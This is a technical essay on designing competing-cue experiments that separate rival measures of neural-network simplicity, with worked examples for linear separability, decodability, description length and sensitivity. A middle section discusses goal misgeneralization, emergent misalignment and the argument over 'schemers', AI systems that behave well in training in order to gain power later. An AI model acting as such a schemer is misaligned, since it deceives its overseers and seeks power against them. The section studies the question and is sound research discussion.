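# Designing cue pairs that separate rival measures of complexity in neural networks

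## How competing-cue experiments work and what they leave undecided

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, the network receives labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Often more than one rule would give the right label for every example, so the data alone do not determine which rule the network learns. It usually learns the simpler one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. They use it to explain why networks do well on new data, and why networks pick up superficial patterns, such as recognising ducks by the water around them.

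The meaning of "simpler" is less clear. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, wrote that "the precise notion of simplicity remains vague". *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) listed several ways earlier work had measured the bias and added another.

Researchers usually study the bias with a competing-cue experiment. They train a network on data that two or more rules fit, then test it on inputs where those rules give different answers. In most of these experiments, one rule is simpler in every sense, so researchers cannot tell from the result which sense matters.

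### A toy case with colour and shape

Suppose a researcher trains a network to sort pictures into class A and class B. Each picture shows one object on a black background, and the object's position and size vary at random. In the training pictures, every class A object is a red circle and every class B object is a blue square. The rules "red means A, blue means B" and "circle means A, square means B" both fit all of these pictures. Colour and shape are therefore both cues, meaning properties of the input that predict the label and that the network could use as its rule. A training set is ambiguous if its competing cues always or nearly always agree.

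After training, the network will probably classify new red circles and blue squares very accurately. This doesn't show which rule it learned, because both rules give the same answers on those pictures. So the researcher tests it on red squares and blue circles. These form the conflict test set, the inputs on which the cues give different labels. A network that puts red squares in class A and blue circles in class B is using colour.

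*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) sets out this design for any number of cues and classes. With two cues, the possible pictures form a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The training pictures come only from the diagonal, where colour and shape indicate the same class. The researchers then test the network on pictures from every cell and score it twice, once with colour as the right answer and once with shape. No network can score 100% both times, because the two answers differ off the diagonal. A network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% on the colour labels and one divided by the number of classes on the shape labels. In the toy case, its shape score is 50%, because it gets the two diagonal cells right and the two conflict cells wrong.

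Real experiments often produce less clear-cut scores. A network whose answers match the colour cue on half of the conflict pictures may be mixing the two cues, guessing, or following a third rule that fits the training set but that the researcher did not have in mind. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces, age, gender and ethnicity together did not account for the networks' accuracy on the diagonal, which suggested that the networks were also using some unlabelled cue.

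The design also depends on each cue's predictivity, which is how often the cue gives the correct label in the training data. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, write it as the probability of the label given the cue, which for two balanced classes runs from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1. In the toy case both cues have a predictivity of 1. If one class A object in ten were instead a blue circle, and there were equal numbers of A and B pictures, colour would give the right label 95% of the time and shape 100% of the time. A network that learned shape might then have done so only because shape was more reliable.

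Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the same point in terms of bits. On their account, a network behaves as if it were minimising the total bits needed to state its rule and to correct the rule's errors, and the bits needed for corrections grow with every extra training example. If both cues predict the label perfectly, neither rule needs corrections, so the two differ only in the bits needed to state them. When the cues are equally predictive, the labels favour neither, so researchers can attribute a steady preference for colour to the cues, the network or the training procedure. Experimenters sometimes make the easier cue less predictive to see how much accuracy a network loses by relying on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a cue from the input,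 can outweigh predictivity.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Suppose the network in the toy case follows colour. Most people would say colour is the simpler cue, and they could mean at least four things by "simpler".

They could mean that colour is linear, which means that a weighted sum of the inputs, compared with a threshold, can compute it. For example, the colour is red if the sum of all the pixels' red values minus the sum of their blue values is positive. No such sum will reliably sort circles from squares when their position and size vary. Shah and colleagues use a graded version of this idea, counting how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs.

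They could also mean that colour is decodable. To test this, researchers show the pictures to an untrained network with random weights, record its internal activity, and fit a simple classifier to predict the object's colour from that activity. If the classifier succeeds, little further processing is needed to extract colour. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two cues predicted the label equally well, networks came to represent more strongly the cue that had been easier to decode before training. Decodability resembles linearity, but the classifier uses the network's internal activity instead of the raw pixels, so the same cue's score can vary between network designs.

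"Simple" can also mean short to describe, as measured by description length, the number of bits needed to state the rule in some fixed language. "Red means A, blue means B" is a short rule. If a coin toss assigned each of 500 shades of colour to A or B, the rule would have no pattern, so stating it would take a list of 500 entries, or 500 bits. Scimeca and colleagues use description length to explain the preference for colour, and Marty and colleagues base their theory on the same measure.

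The remaining meaning is that a cue is insensitive, which means that small changes to the input rarely change its value. If 101 switches are set at random, the question "are most of them on?" is fairly insensitive. Flipping one switch changes the answer only if the other 100 are split 50–50, which happens about 8% of the time. The question "is an odd number of them on?" is as sensitive as possible, since every flip changes the answer. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a counterpart, for on-off inputs, to the smoothness of a continuous function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are biased toward low-sensitivity functions when their weights are random.

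The switch example also shows that these four properties differ. "Is an odd number on?" takes no more words to state than "Are most of them on?", but it is far more sensitive, and no weighted sum can compute it.

### Why the usual result supports no measure over the others

Scored on all four measures, the cues in the toy case come out like this.

| Meaning of "simple" | Colour (red or blue) | Shape (circle or square) | Predicted winner |
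|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One weighted sum of pixel values | No weighted sum is reliable | Colour |
| Decodable | Easy to read from an untrained network | Harder to read | Colour |
| Short to describe | Compare two totals | Describe two outlines at any position and size | Colour |
| Insensitive | At least 158 pixels must change | At most 86 pixels must change | Colour |

The pixel counts are for an object 20 pixels across. A square of that width covers 400 pixels and a circle about 314, so turning the circle into a square means filling in about 86 pixels. If an object's colour is the colour of most of its pixels, changing it means repainting at least 158 pixels for the circle and 201 for the square. This row of the table is the least certain because sensitivity, strictly speaking, concerns single changes, and changing one pixel would almost never alter either cue in pictures this clean.

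Under all four measures in the table, the network should follow colour, so that result can't show which measure is right. For example, a researcher might give each of the four explanations a 25% chance of being right and assume a 90% chance that the network will follow the cue favoured by the right one. If the network then follows colour, the updated chance for each explanation is (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (4 × 0.25 × 0.9), which is still 25%, because the result was equally likely under all four. Training a hundred more networks on the same pictures would not change these probabilities.

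A single result can be informative with a different pair of cues. Suppose two of the measures favour cue X, the other two favour cue Y, and the network follows X. Each explanation that favoured X now has a probability of 0.225 ÷ 0.5, or 45%, and each that favoured Y drops to 5%. Two cues form a dissociating pair if at least two complexity measures rank them in opposite orders.

Testing colour against shape is still worthwhile, although it cannot distinguish among the four explanations. A consistent preference for colour is evidence against the idea that networks have no preference between equally predictive cues, and a consistent preference for shape would have been evidence against all four.

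The measures often agree because they are mathematically related. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* notes that sensitivity has a polynomial relation to several other measures of complexity, including the depth of the decision tree needed to compute a function. Roughly, if one of these measures is very large, the others cannot be tiny. There is still plenty of room for two measures to rank a particular pair of cues differently, but a researcher who picks an "easy" cue and a "hard" cue by intuition will tend to get a pair whose ranking is the same on every measure.

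### Why the meaning matters for arguments about AI goals

A cue can also serve as a goal. In one experiment, an agent learned by trial and error to reach a yellow line in a maze. When tested in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, it generally went for the gem. If the designer wanted it to seek lines, this is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend. In a follow-up study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced the behaviour largely to which colour channel of the image an agent happened to rely on.

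A looser parallel comes from language models trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples. The examples fit both the rule "behave badly on this task" and the rule "behave badly in general". *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule but tend to learn the general one, which the researchers measured as more stable and more efficient.

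Some arguments about future AI systems rest on the same kind of preference. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce "schemers", AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting them is that training may favour simple goals. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, because power is useful for almost any goal, while a system that performs well without scheming needs a more specific goal. Because so many goals could lead to scheming, the simplest of them is likely to be simpler than the goal the designers wanted.

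Carlsmith puts the overall chance of scheming at about 25%, under stated assumptions about the system and its training, but gives the simplicity argument little independent weight. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, distinguishes the length of the program one would write to reproduce what a network does from the number of parameters (weights) the network uses to do it. By either measure, a simpler goal may save very little. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own code, so if pointing to a goal takes one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters in a model that may have a trillion.

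*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay written in reply, calls "simplicity" a highly ambiguous term. It argues that if simplicity means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then "simpler" just means "more likely" and cannot explain why anything is likely. The essay relies instead on biases that researchers have observed in real networks, including one toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. It argues that scheming is the more complex option by this measure, because a schemer would have to switch from good behaviour to bad on some subtle sign that it could get away with it. In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith agreed that the term is ambiguous and welcomed arguments from the known biases of training, but said that the case for a bias against schemers still had to be made in detail.

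The argument for scheming depends on a measure like description length or parameter count, while this part of the reply depends on insensitivity. Both descriptions of a schemer could be accurate, since its goal could be short to state while its behaviour is sensitive to small changes in the input. Schemers and non-schemers would then form something like a dissociating pair, and predicting which of them training favours would require knowing which measure training follows. An experiment in which colour beats shape cannot help determine which measure that is.

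An experiment with a cue pair that separates the rival measures would help more, though inferring anything about goals from cues would still be a large step. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that people who appeal to simplicity in this debate usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of the other weights involved in pursuing it. A competing-cue experiment tests the rule that the whole network computes. For a schemer, that rule would include the reasoning about when to behave well and when to stop, which, as Carlsmith notes, may need parameters of its own.

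## Scoring a cue on each complexity measure

To find a cue pair on which the measures disagree, a researcher must score each cue on each measure. Two small cues illustrate the calculations. The input is a string of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first cue is the value of bit 1, and the second is the exclusive-or (XOR) of bits 1 and 2, which is 1 if exactly one of those bits is 1.

### Linear separability and polynomial degree

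A cue is linearly separable if some weights w1, w2, … and some threshold t make it equal 1 exactly when w1x1 + w2x2 + … > t. Bit 1 is linearly separable, with w1 = 1, the other weights at 0 and t = 0.5. XOR is not linearly separable. It is 0 on 00, so t cannot be negative. It is 1 on 10 and 01, so w1 and w2 must each exceed t. Their sum then also exceeds t, which gives 1 on 11, where XOR is 0. For cues on more bits, a linear-programming solver can check whether any weights and threshold satisfy the inequalities for every input.

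Some researchers prefer a graded score, such as the accuracy of the best linear rule. For XOR that is 75%, since "x1 + x2 > 0.5" fails only on 11. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear rule, scores only at chance on the same cue. Neither bit alone predicts the XOR, so the fit that minimises the average log loss sets both weights to zero and gives every input a probability of 50%.

Polynomial degree is a different property, although people call both "linearity". Every cue on bits equals exactly one polynomial in which no bit appears twice in a term, and the degree is the number of bits in the longest term. For example, bit 1 is x1, which has degree 1, and XOR is x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, which has degree 2. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats degree as both a measure of a function's non-linearity and a rough stand-in for description length.

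The majority of nine bits is linearly separable but has degree 9, the highest possible. It is separable because it is 1 exactly when the sum of the bits exceeds 4.5. Its degree is 9 because the product of all nine bits appears in its polynomial with a nonzero coefficient. That coefficient is the number of inputs with an odd number of bits on for which the cue is 1, minus the number with an even number of bits on for which the cue is 1. There are 126 + 36 + 1 = 163 inputs with five, seven or nine bits on, and 84 + 9 = 93 with six or eight, so the coefficient is 70. XOR of two bits has only degree 2 but is not linearly separable.

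### Decodability from an untrained network

A probe is a simple classifier that scores decodability from one layer of the untrained network at a time. Hermann and Lampinen used multinomial logistic regression as their probe, and the scores varied a lot with the network. On pictures of large letters built out of small letters, where chance was 4.3%, the probe identified either letter more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, but only about 25% of the time from the deeper ResNet-50. On their other image set, colour was the easiest cue to decode in both networks, followed by shape and then texture.

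The probe has to be weak because, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, an unlimited probe can decode from an early layer anything that it could decode from a later one. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a decoder may be able to recover an object's identity from the retina's activity even though the retina does not recognise objects. Most researchers therefore restrict the probe to linear rules, assuming that the next layer could read the cue in the same way. Ivanova and colleagues note, however, that most steps between layers are non-linear.

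The two small cues show that the probe's settings matter too. Suppose the two input bits, x1 and x2, are each coded as −1 or +1, and the network has one very wide hidden layer. Each unit outputs w1x1 + w2x2 if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, with w1 and w2 drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The similarity of two inputs is the product of a unit's outputs on them, averaged over all the units. It is 1 for identical inputs, 1/π (about 0.318) for inputs that differ in one bit, and 0 for inputs that differ in both, because a unit with a positive output on one outputs 0 on the other.

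The strength s of a cue in this layer is an input's total similarity to the inputs with the same cue value, including itself, minus its total similarity to the rest. For bit 1, s = (1 + 0.318) − (0.318 + 0) = 1. For XOR, s = (1 + 0) − (0.318 + 0.318) = 0.363. Suppose we divide the units' outputs by the square root of the width and fit a linear probe to all four inputs by least squares, with a penalty λ on the sum of its squared weights. The probe then outputs the correct value multiplied by s ÷ (s + λ). With λ = 1, that factor is 0.5 for bit 1 and 0.267 for XOR. The share of variance explained, R², is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for bit 1 and 1 − 0.733² = 0.46 for XOR.

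With no penalty, both cues have an R² of 1 and the difference disappears. It also disappears if the researcher reports accuracy, which is 100% for both cues at any penalty, because shrinking an output does not change its sign. A decodability score is therefore hard to interpret without the layer's width, the number of inputs, the penalty and the type of score. In larger problems the researcher should also test the probe on new inputs, because a probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, if the layer has as many units as the probe has training examples.

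High decodability does not imply linear separability. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns that, in brain recordings, a decoder can beat chance on classes that are not separable, and that claiming separability requires attributing every remaining error to measurement noise. An artificial network's activity contains no measurement noise, so that explanation rarely applies.

#### V-information

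V-information builds the limits on the probe into the definition. Let V be the set of permitted probes. H_V(z) is the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach on cue z without seeing the input, and H_V(z|x) is the lowest with the input x. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z|x)

Encrypting the images leaves the ordinary mutual information between image and cue unchanged, since the encryption is reversible, but it lowers the V-information because no simple probe can undo the encryption.

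Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, turned this into a complexity score. With linear probes and Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the V-information equals the cue's variance times R². They average it over a network's layers and subtract the average from 1:

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z)

Here f_ℓ(x) is the activity of layer ℓ and n is the number of layers. A cue that a linear probe can read at every layer scores near 0, and one that it can read only at the last layer scores near 1. For the two small cues, the raw input and the wide hidden layer count as the two layers, and the probe is fitted without a penalty. The probe's R² for bit 1 is 1 in both layers, so K = 0. For XOR, R² is 0 in the raw input and 1 in the hidden layer, so K = 0.5.

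Fel and colleagues scored 10,000 features of a trained ResNet-50. Their formula assumes that each layer makes the feature as easy for the probe to read as any layer at that depth could. They say this assumption clearly fails early in training, and that when it does, the score can exaggerate complexity. A competing-cue experiment requires computing K before training, when the network has had no chance to meet the assumption. K then measures how hard the cue is to read from that particular network, which may be more than the cue's lowest possible complexity.

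### Description length

Description length has several versions, which can give very different numbers. All of them build on the total introduced earlier, which is the bits for a rule plus the bits for its errors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this total a two-part code. A perfectly predictive cue leaves no errors to encode, so only the bits for the rule count.

#### Program length

A cue's description length is the length of the shortest program that computes it in a chosen language. If the language has a name for each of 20 input bits, plus AND, OR and NOT, it has 23 symbols, at log2 23 = 4.52 bits each. Programs need no brackets if operators come before their inputs. Bit 1 takes one symbol, or 4.5 bits. XOR is "x1 or x2, and not both", which takes eight symbols, or 36.2 bits. If XOR is added to the language as an operator, there are 24 symbols at 4.58 bits each, and XOR takes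 three of them, or 13.8 bits.

The choice of language matters less for long programs, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. The cues in these experiments are so short that this fixed number can exceed the whole score. For example, "an odd number of these nine bits are on" takes 17 symbols in a language with an XOR operator, but listing every case in which it is true takes 256 entries of nine bits each.

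Program length also ignores running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no efficient procedure can tell from coin tosses (assuming, as most cryptographers do, that such generators exist). The paper's alternative is to consider only programs that finish within a time limit. By that measure, the generator's output is almost pure noise, with almost no structure. A cue built from such a generator would have a short program that no network could realistically learn from examples.

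#### The smallest network that fits

Hermann and Lampinen defined the difficulty of a cue by the smallest network that can extract it, and a researcher can measure that network's size by counting its parameters. With two inputs, bit 1 needs only one unit, which has three parameters (two weights and a threshold). XOR needs two hidden units and an output unit, each with three parameters, for a total of nine. Two hidden units are enough because max(0, x1 + x2) − 2 max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) equals the XOR on all four inputs. One ordinary hidden unit isn't enough, because its output only rises or only falls as its weighted sum grows, so it can produce only one straight boundary.

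This count depends on the type of unit. If units output the absolute value of their weighted sum, one unit with three parameters can compute XOR as |x1 − x2|, so XOR needs the same number of units and parameters as bit 1. In larger problems, a researcher would have to find the count by training smaller and smaller networks until one failed, and a failure might only mean that training had missed an existing solution.

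#### Prequential code length

The prequential code avoids having to write the rule down. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain it with two people. Alice has the inputs and their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. They share the same untrained model, random seed and training algorithm. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, at log2 C bits each if there are C classes. Both then train on that block, which gives them identical models. Alice uses the model's predictions to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. A label to which the current model gives probability p costs −log2 p bits. If p_i is the model in use when Alice sends label i, the total is:

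L_preq = Σ −log2 p_i(y_i | x_i)

Bob ends up with all the labels and, by retraining once more, with the final model p_N, although Alice never sent a single weight. The total must therefore cover both the labels and the model. Marty and colleagues separate the two by adding and subtracting the cost of the labels under the final model:

L_preq = Σ [log2 p_N(y_i | x_i) − log2 p_i(y_i | x_i)] + Σ −log2 p_N(y_i | x_i)

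The second sum is the code length the labels would have needed if Bob had had the trained model from the start. The first sum is the extra code length for the labels Alice sent while the model was still learning, and it estimates the rule's description length. It is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of loss per label against the number of labels seen. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this area the regret and argues that it should never be negative for a reasonable training procedure.

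In an invented example with 1,600 two-class labels, the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode. The next 100 take 0.6 bits each, the next 200 take 0.3, the next 400 take 0.1, and the last 800 take 0.02. The total is 100 + 60 + 60 + 40 + 16 = 276 bits. If the final model's loss is 0.01 bits per label, encoding all 1,600 labels with that model would take 16 bits, so the rule's estimated description length is 276 − 16 = 260 bits.

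Retraining for every label would be too slow, so researchers divide the data into increasingly large blocks and retrain only at the start of each one. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data, with later endpoints continuing to roughly double. Even so, the amount of computation required limited Marty and colleagues to small images and small networks.

The area between the learning curve and its final level can be misleading when the model fails to learn the cue. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 1 bit per label throughout training, so its learning curve is flat and the area is zero. The cue then appears to be the simplest possible, even though the model could not learn it. Researchers should therefore check that the final loss is close to zero before comparing areas.

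The code length of the two small cues depends on the learner. A learner that memorises the label for each combination of bits 1 and 2 needs 1 bit the first time it sees each of the four combinations, so both cues have a code length of 4 bits. A second learner starts with four possible rules, "always 0" (probability 10%), "bit 1" (40%), "bit 2" (40%) and "XOR" (10%), and drops any rule that gets a label wrong. The product of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels equals the starting probability of the rule that remains. The code length is therefore −log2 0.4 ≈ 1.3 bits for bit 1 and −log2 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits for XOR.

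#### Code length as a score for probes

Voita and Titov applied the same code to probes, so that the score reflects both a probe's final performance and the effort needed to reach it. They tested it on ELMo, a language model from 2018. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. Another predicted a control label, a tag assigned at random to each distinct word, which a probe can learn only by memorising the vocabulary. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real parts of speech (93.7%). The code was shorter for the parts of speech, as it should be, at 173,000 bits against 302,000 for the random tags. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight cases and code length in none.

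The difference between probe accuracy and code length matters for decodability scores, which come from untrained networks. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code length rose from 192,000 bits to 294,000. Two cues with nearly the same probe accuracy could differ just as much in code length.

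### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a cue f at an input x is the number of bits whose flip would change the cue's value:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

Average, maximum and minimum sensitivity are the mean, largest and smallest values of s over all inputs. The three are equal for bit 1, where s is 1 at every input, and for XOR, where s is always 2. They differ for the majority of nine bits. When exactly five bits are on, turning off any of those five changes the answer, and when exactly four are on, turning on any of the other five changes it. So s is 5 at these 252 of the 512 inputs and 0 at the rest. The maximum is therefore 5, the minimum is 0, and the average is 5 × 252 ÷ 512 = 2.46.

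To compare inputs of different lengths, *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* divides the average by the number of bits. With 20 bits, bit 1 scores 0.05 and XOR scores 0.10. For inputs longer than ten bits, the paper estimates the average from 10,000 random strings.

The average also depends on which inputs are common. If all 512 inputs are equally likely, the cue "all nine bits are on" has an average sensitivity of only 18 ÷ 512 = 0.035, because all nine flips matter when every bit is on and one flip matters at each of the nine inputs with a single bit off. If each bit is instead on 90% of the time, the chance that all nine are on is 0.9^9 = 0.387, and the chance that exactly one is off is also 0.387. The average becomes 9 × 0.387 + 1 × 0.387 = 3.87, about 110 times higher. XOR stays at 2 under both distributions, so the change reverses the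 ranking of the two cues. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* notes that earlier studies measured sensitivity on evenly spaced inputs, which may look nothing like a network's training data.

### Scores for inputs that are not bits

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) used three measures that work on real-valued inputs. They evaluated a function on a regular grid, with 64 points along each input dimension, and treated the result as an image.

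The Fourier measure breaks this image into waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by each wave's strength:

C = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ ÷ Σ |f̃(k)|

where k is the frequency and |f̃(k)| the strength. The second measure has the same form but uses Chebyshev polynomials in place of waves and their order in place of frequency. On this measure the function x1 scores 1, and x1x2, which is XOR when bits are −1 and +1 (up to a change of sign), scores √2, or 1.41. For compressibility, they round the outputs to ten levels, read the grid column by column, run a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which replaces repeated sequences with references to a dictionary, and count the dictionary's entries.

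The grid has 4,096 points for two inputs and would have about 10^18 for ten, so Teney and colleagues computed the first two measures only for functions of two inputs. For images, they applied the compression measure to points along random straight lines through the input space. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) avoids the same problem for polynomials by fitting them along paths that interpolate between data points. Averaging also loses detail, so a function that mixes very low and very high frequencies can score the same as one made only of medium frequencies.

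For text, *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* replaces each word in a sentence ten times with a random word and counts how often the model's answer changes.

### The two cues side by side

| Measure | Bit 1 | XOR | Settings behind the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable | Yes | No | Raw bits as input |
| Polynomial degree | 1 | 2 | None |
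| Decodability (R²) | 0.75 | 0.46 | Very wide random layer, all four inputs, penalty of 1 |
| V-information score K | 0 | 0.5 | Raw input and one hidden layer, no penalty |
| Program length | 4.5 bits | 36.2 bits | 20 inputs; AND, OR and NOT |
| Smallest network | 3 parameters | 9 parameters | Two inputs, ordinary units |
| Prequential code length | 1.3 bits | 3.3 bits | Learner that starts with 40% on bit 1, 10% on XOR |
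| Average sensitivity | 1 | 2 | None for these two cues |

Every row makes bit 1 the simpler cue, so this pair would not separate the measures.

### Cues that agree on the training data

A cue's score can be misleading if the researcher computes it on the ambiguous training set. Suppose the inputs have three bits, one cue is bit 1, and the other is the XOR of bits 2 and 3. The training set contains only the four inputs on which the cues agree: 000, 011, 101 and 110. A probe or a prequential code computed from these inputs would give both cues the same score.

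Sensitivity is a bigger problem because no two of the four inputs differ in exactly one bit. Flipping any bit therefore gives an input outside the training set, which has no label in the training data. Degree is ambiguous too, since x1 (degree 1) and x2 + x3 − 2x2x3 (degree 2) both fit the labels. Both measures are defined for a function on all eight inputs, and there are 2^4 = 16 ways to fill in the four missing values. One gives bit 1, another gives the XOR of bits 2 and 3, and the remaining 14 give other rules.

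The remedy is to score each cue on separate data in which the cues vary independently. Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability on images of this kind, and Marty and colleagues shuffled every feature except the one they were scoring. With photographs, the researcher also has to decide which inputs to include. Most possible arrangements of pixels are not pictures of anything, so a cue such as "the object is round" has no value on them, and its sensitivity is undefined.

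### Scores that depend on the learner

Prequential code length has a circularity problem. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes it as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. Marty and colleagues note that any prior knowledge built into the learner changes the score, and that a "simple" rule in this sense is one the learner picks up from few examples.

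The four-rule learner above is the extreme case, because its code length for a cue is just its starting probability for that cue, converted into bits. If it then prefers bit 1 to XOR, the code lengths predict this perfectly but don't explain it, since they only restate the preference in bits. Swapping the starting probabilities would make XOR the "simpler" cue.

The same worry applies to real networks, though they are less transparent. If networks follow whichever cue has the shorter prequential code, and the same type of network computed the code, they may favour short rules or only rules they learn quickly. The result would therefore be weak evidence for description length over rival measures. It would still be informative, because the code lengths are computed for each cue alone, and a network could learn one cue faster in isolation yet follow the other when both are present.

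A researcher can reduce the circularity by computing code lengths with learners unlike the network under test, such as decision trees or a different type of network, and checking whether the cues rank in the same order. Pretrained networks need particular care because they may have already learned part of a cue, which would shorten its code length.

Decodability and the size of the smallest network have a milder form of the problem. Neither is scored from a trained network's preferences, but both depend on the network's design, which also affects what the network learns. Separability, degree, program length and sensitivity involve no learner. Their results depend on choices the researcher can state in advance: how to code the inputs, which language to use and which inputs to treat as common.

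### How closely the measures agree

If bits and cue values are −1 and +1, a cue's average sensitivity equals the average degree of its polynomial terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. The majority of three bits, for example, is ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3. Each squared coefficient is ¼, so the weighted average is ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5. Counting flips gives the same figure, because six of the eight inputs each have two bits that change the majority when flipped, and 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. Since average sensitivity is a weighted average of the terms' degrees, it can never exceed the polynomial's degree, which is the highest of them, though it can be far below it.

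The polynomial relation between sensitivity and degree holds for maximum sensitivity but not for average sensitivity. "All nine bits are on" has degree 9 and a maximum sensitivity of 9, but an average sensitivity of 0.035. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* states that low-sensitivity functions have short descriptions, but that the converse can fail. For example, the odd-number question from the switch example has a short description but high sensitivity.

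Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for its own class of networks, the smallest norm of the weights that can produce a string, raised to a power, approaches a constant times K ÷ log2 K as K grows. The theorem concerns very long descriptions, so it doesn't apply to cues that take a few dozen bits.

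Complexity measures often agree closely when tested. Teney and colleagues found that their Fourier, polynomial and compression scores correlated closely across networks with random weights. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* found a significant correlation between a function's average sensitivity and the size of its smallest logical expression, using 200,000 random networks on seven-bit inputs. Fel and colleagues added noise to images and found that features with a higher K changed more, which connects decodability to sensitivity. K also correlated at about 0.5 with how late in training a feature became decodable.

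Voita and Titov compared description lengths estimated with the prequential code and a variational code. The variational code directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The two codes gave consistent results about which tasks were harder. They called this surprising because an earlier study of image classifiers had found that the variational code compressed very poorly.

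These correlations describe functions that random or trained networks compute, many of which are simple on every measure. A researcher can still deliberately choose a pair on which the measures disagree. For example, majority of nine and XOR are both easy to state, but only majority is linearly separable, while XOR has the lower degree.

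## Why well-known cue pairs do not separate the measures

Three studies did much to establish that networks prefer simple cues. Shah and colleagues set linear cues against more jagged ones, Hermann and Lampinen set a linear cue against an exclusive-or, and Scimeca and colleagues set colour, scale, shape and orientation against one another. Each group scored its cues on only one or two of the four measures. A reader can estimate most of the missing scores from the published designs, and on nearly all of these estimates the cue that the networks followed is simpler.

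### Linear cues against slabs

Shah and colleagues built inputs from 50 numbers, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. In their dataset LMS-5, one number is a linear cue, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for class +1 and between −1 and −0.1 for class −1. The other 49 are "5-slab" cues, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes. They rotated the data at random so that no cue lined up with a single input coordinate, then trained networks on 50,000 examples.

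To see which cue a network used, Shah and colleagues randomised a cue's values across the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Randomising the linear cue lowered the network's score to 0.5, the level of guessing, while randomising all 49 slab cues left it at a perfect 1.0. The score also stayed at 1.0 when they randomised 249 slab cues in a larger version. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear cue reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were learnable. For a simplified dataset with one linear cue and one 3-slab cue, they also proved that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely almost entirely on the linear cue, even if the gap between the classes is much narrower on that cue.

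The number of straight pieces is the only score in this table taken from the study. The other scores are inferences from the formulas Shah and colleagues give for generating the data.

| Measure | Linear | 5-slab | 7-slab | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces in the boundary | 1 | 4 | 6 | Stated in the study |
| Best accuracy with one cut-off | 100% | 68.8% | 62.5% | Inferred |
| Decodability before training | Highest | Probably lower | Probably lowest | Inferred |
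| Thresholds needed to state the rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | Inferred, for a language with absolute values |
| Average distance to the nearest boundary | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.13 | Inferred |

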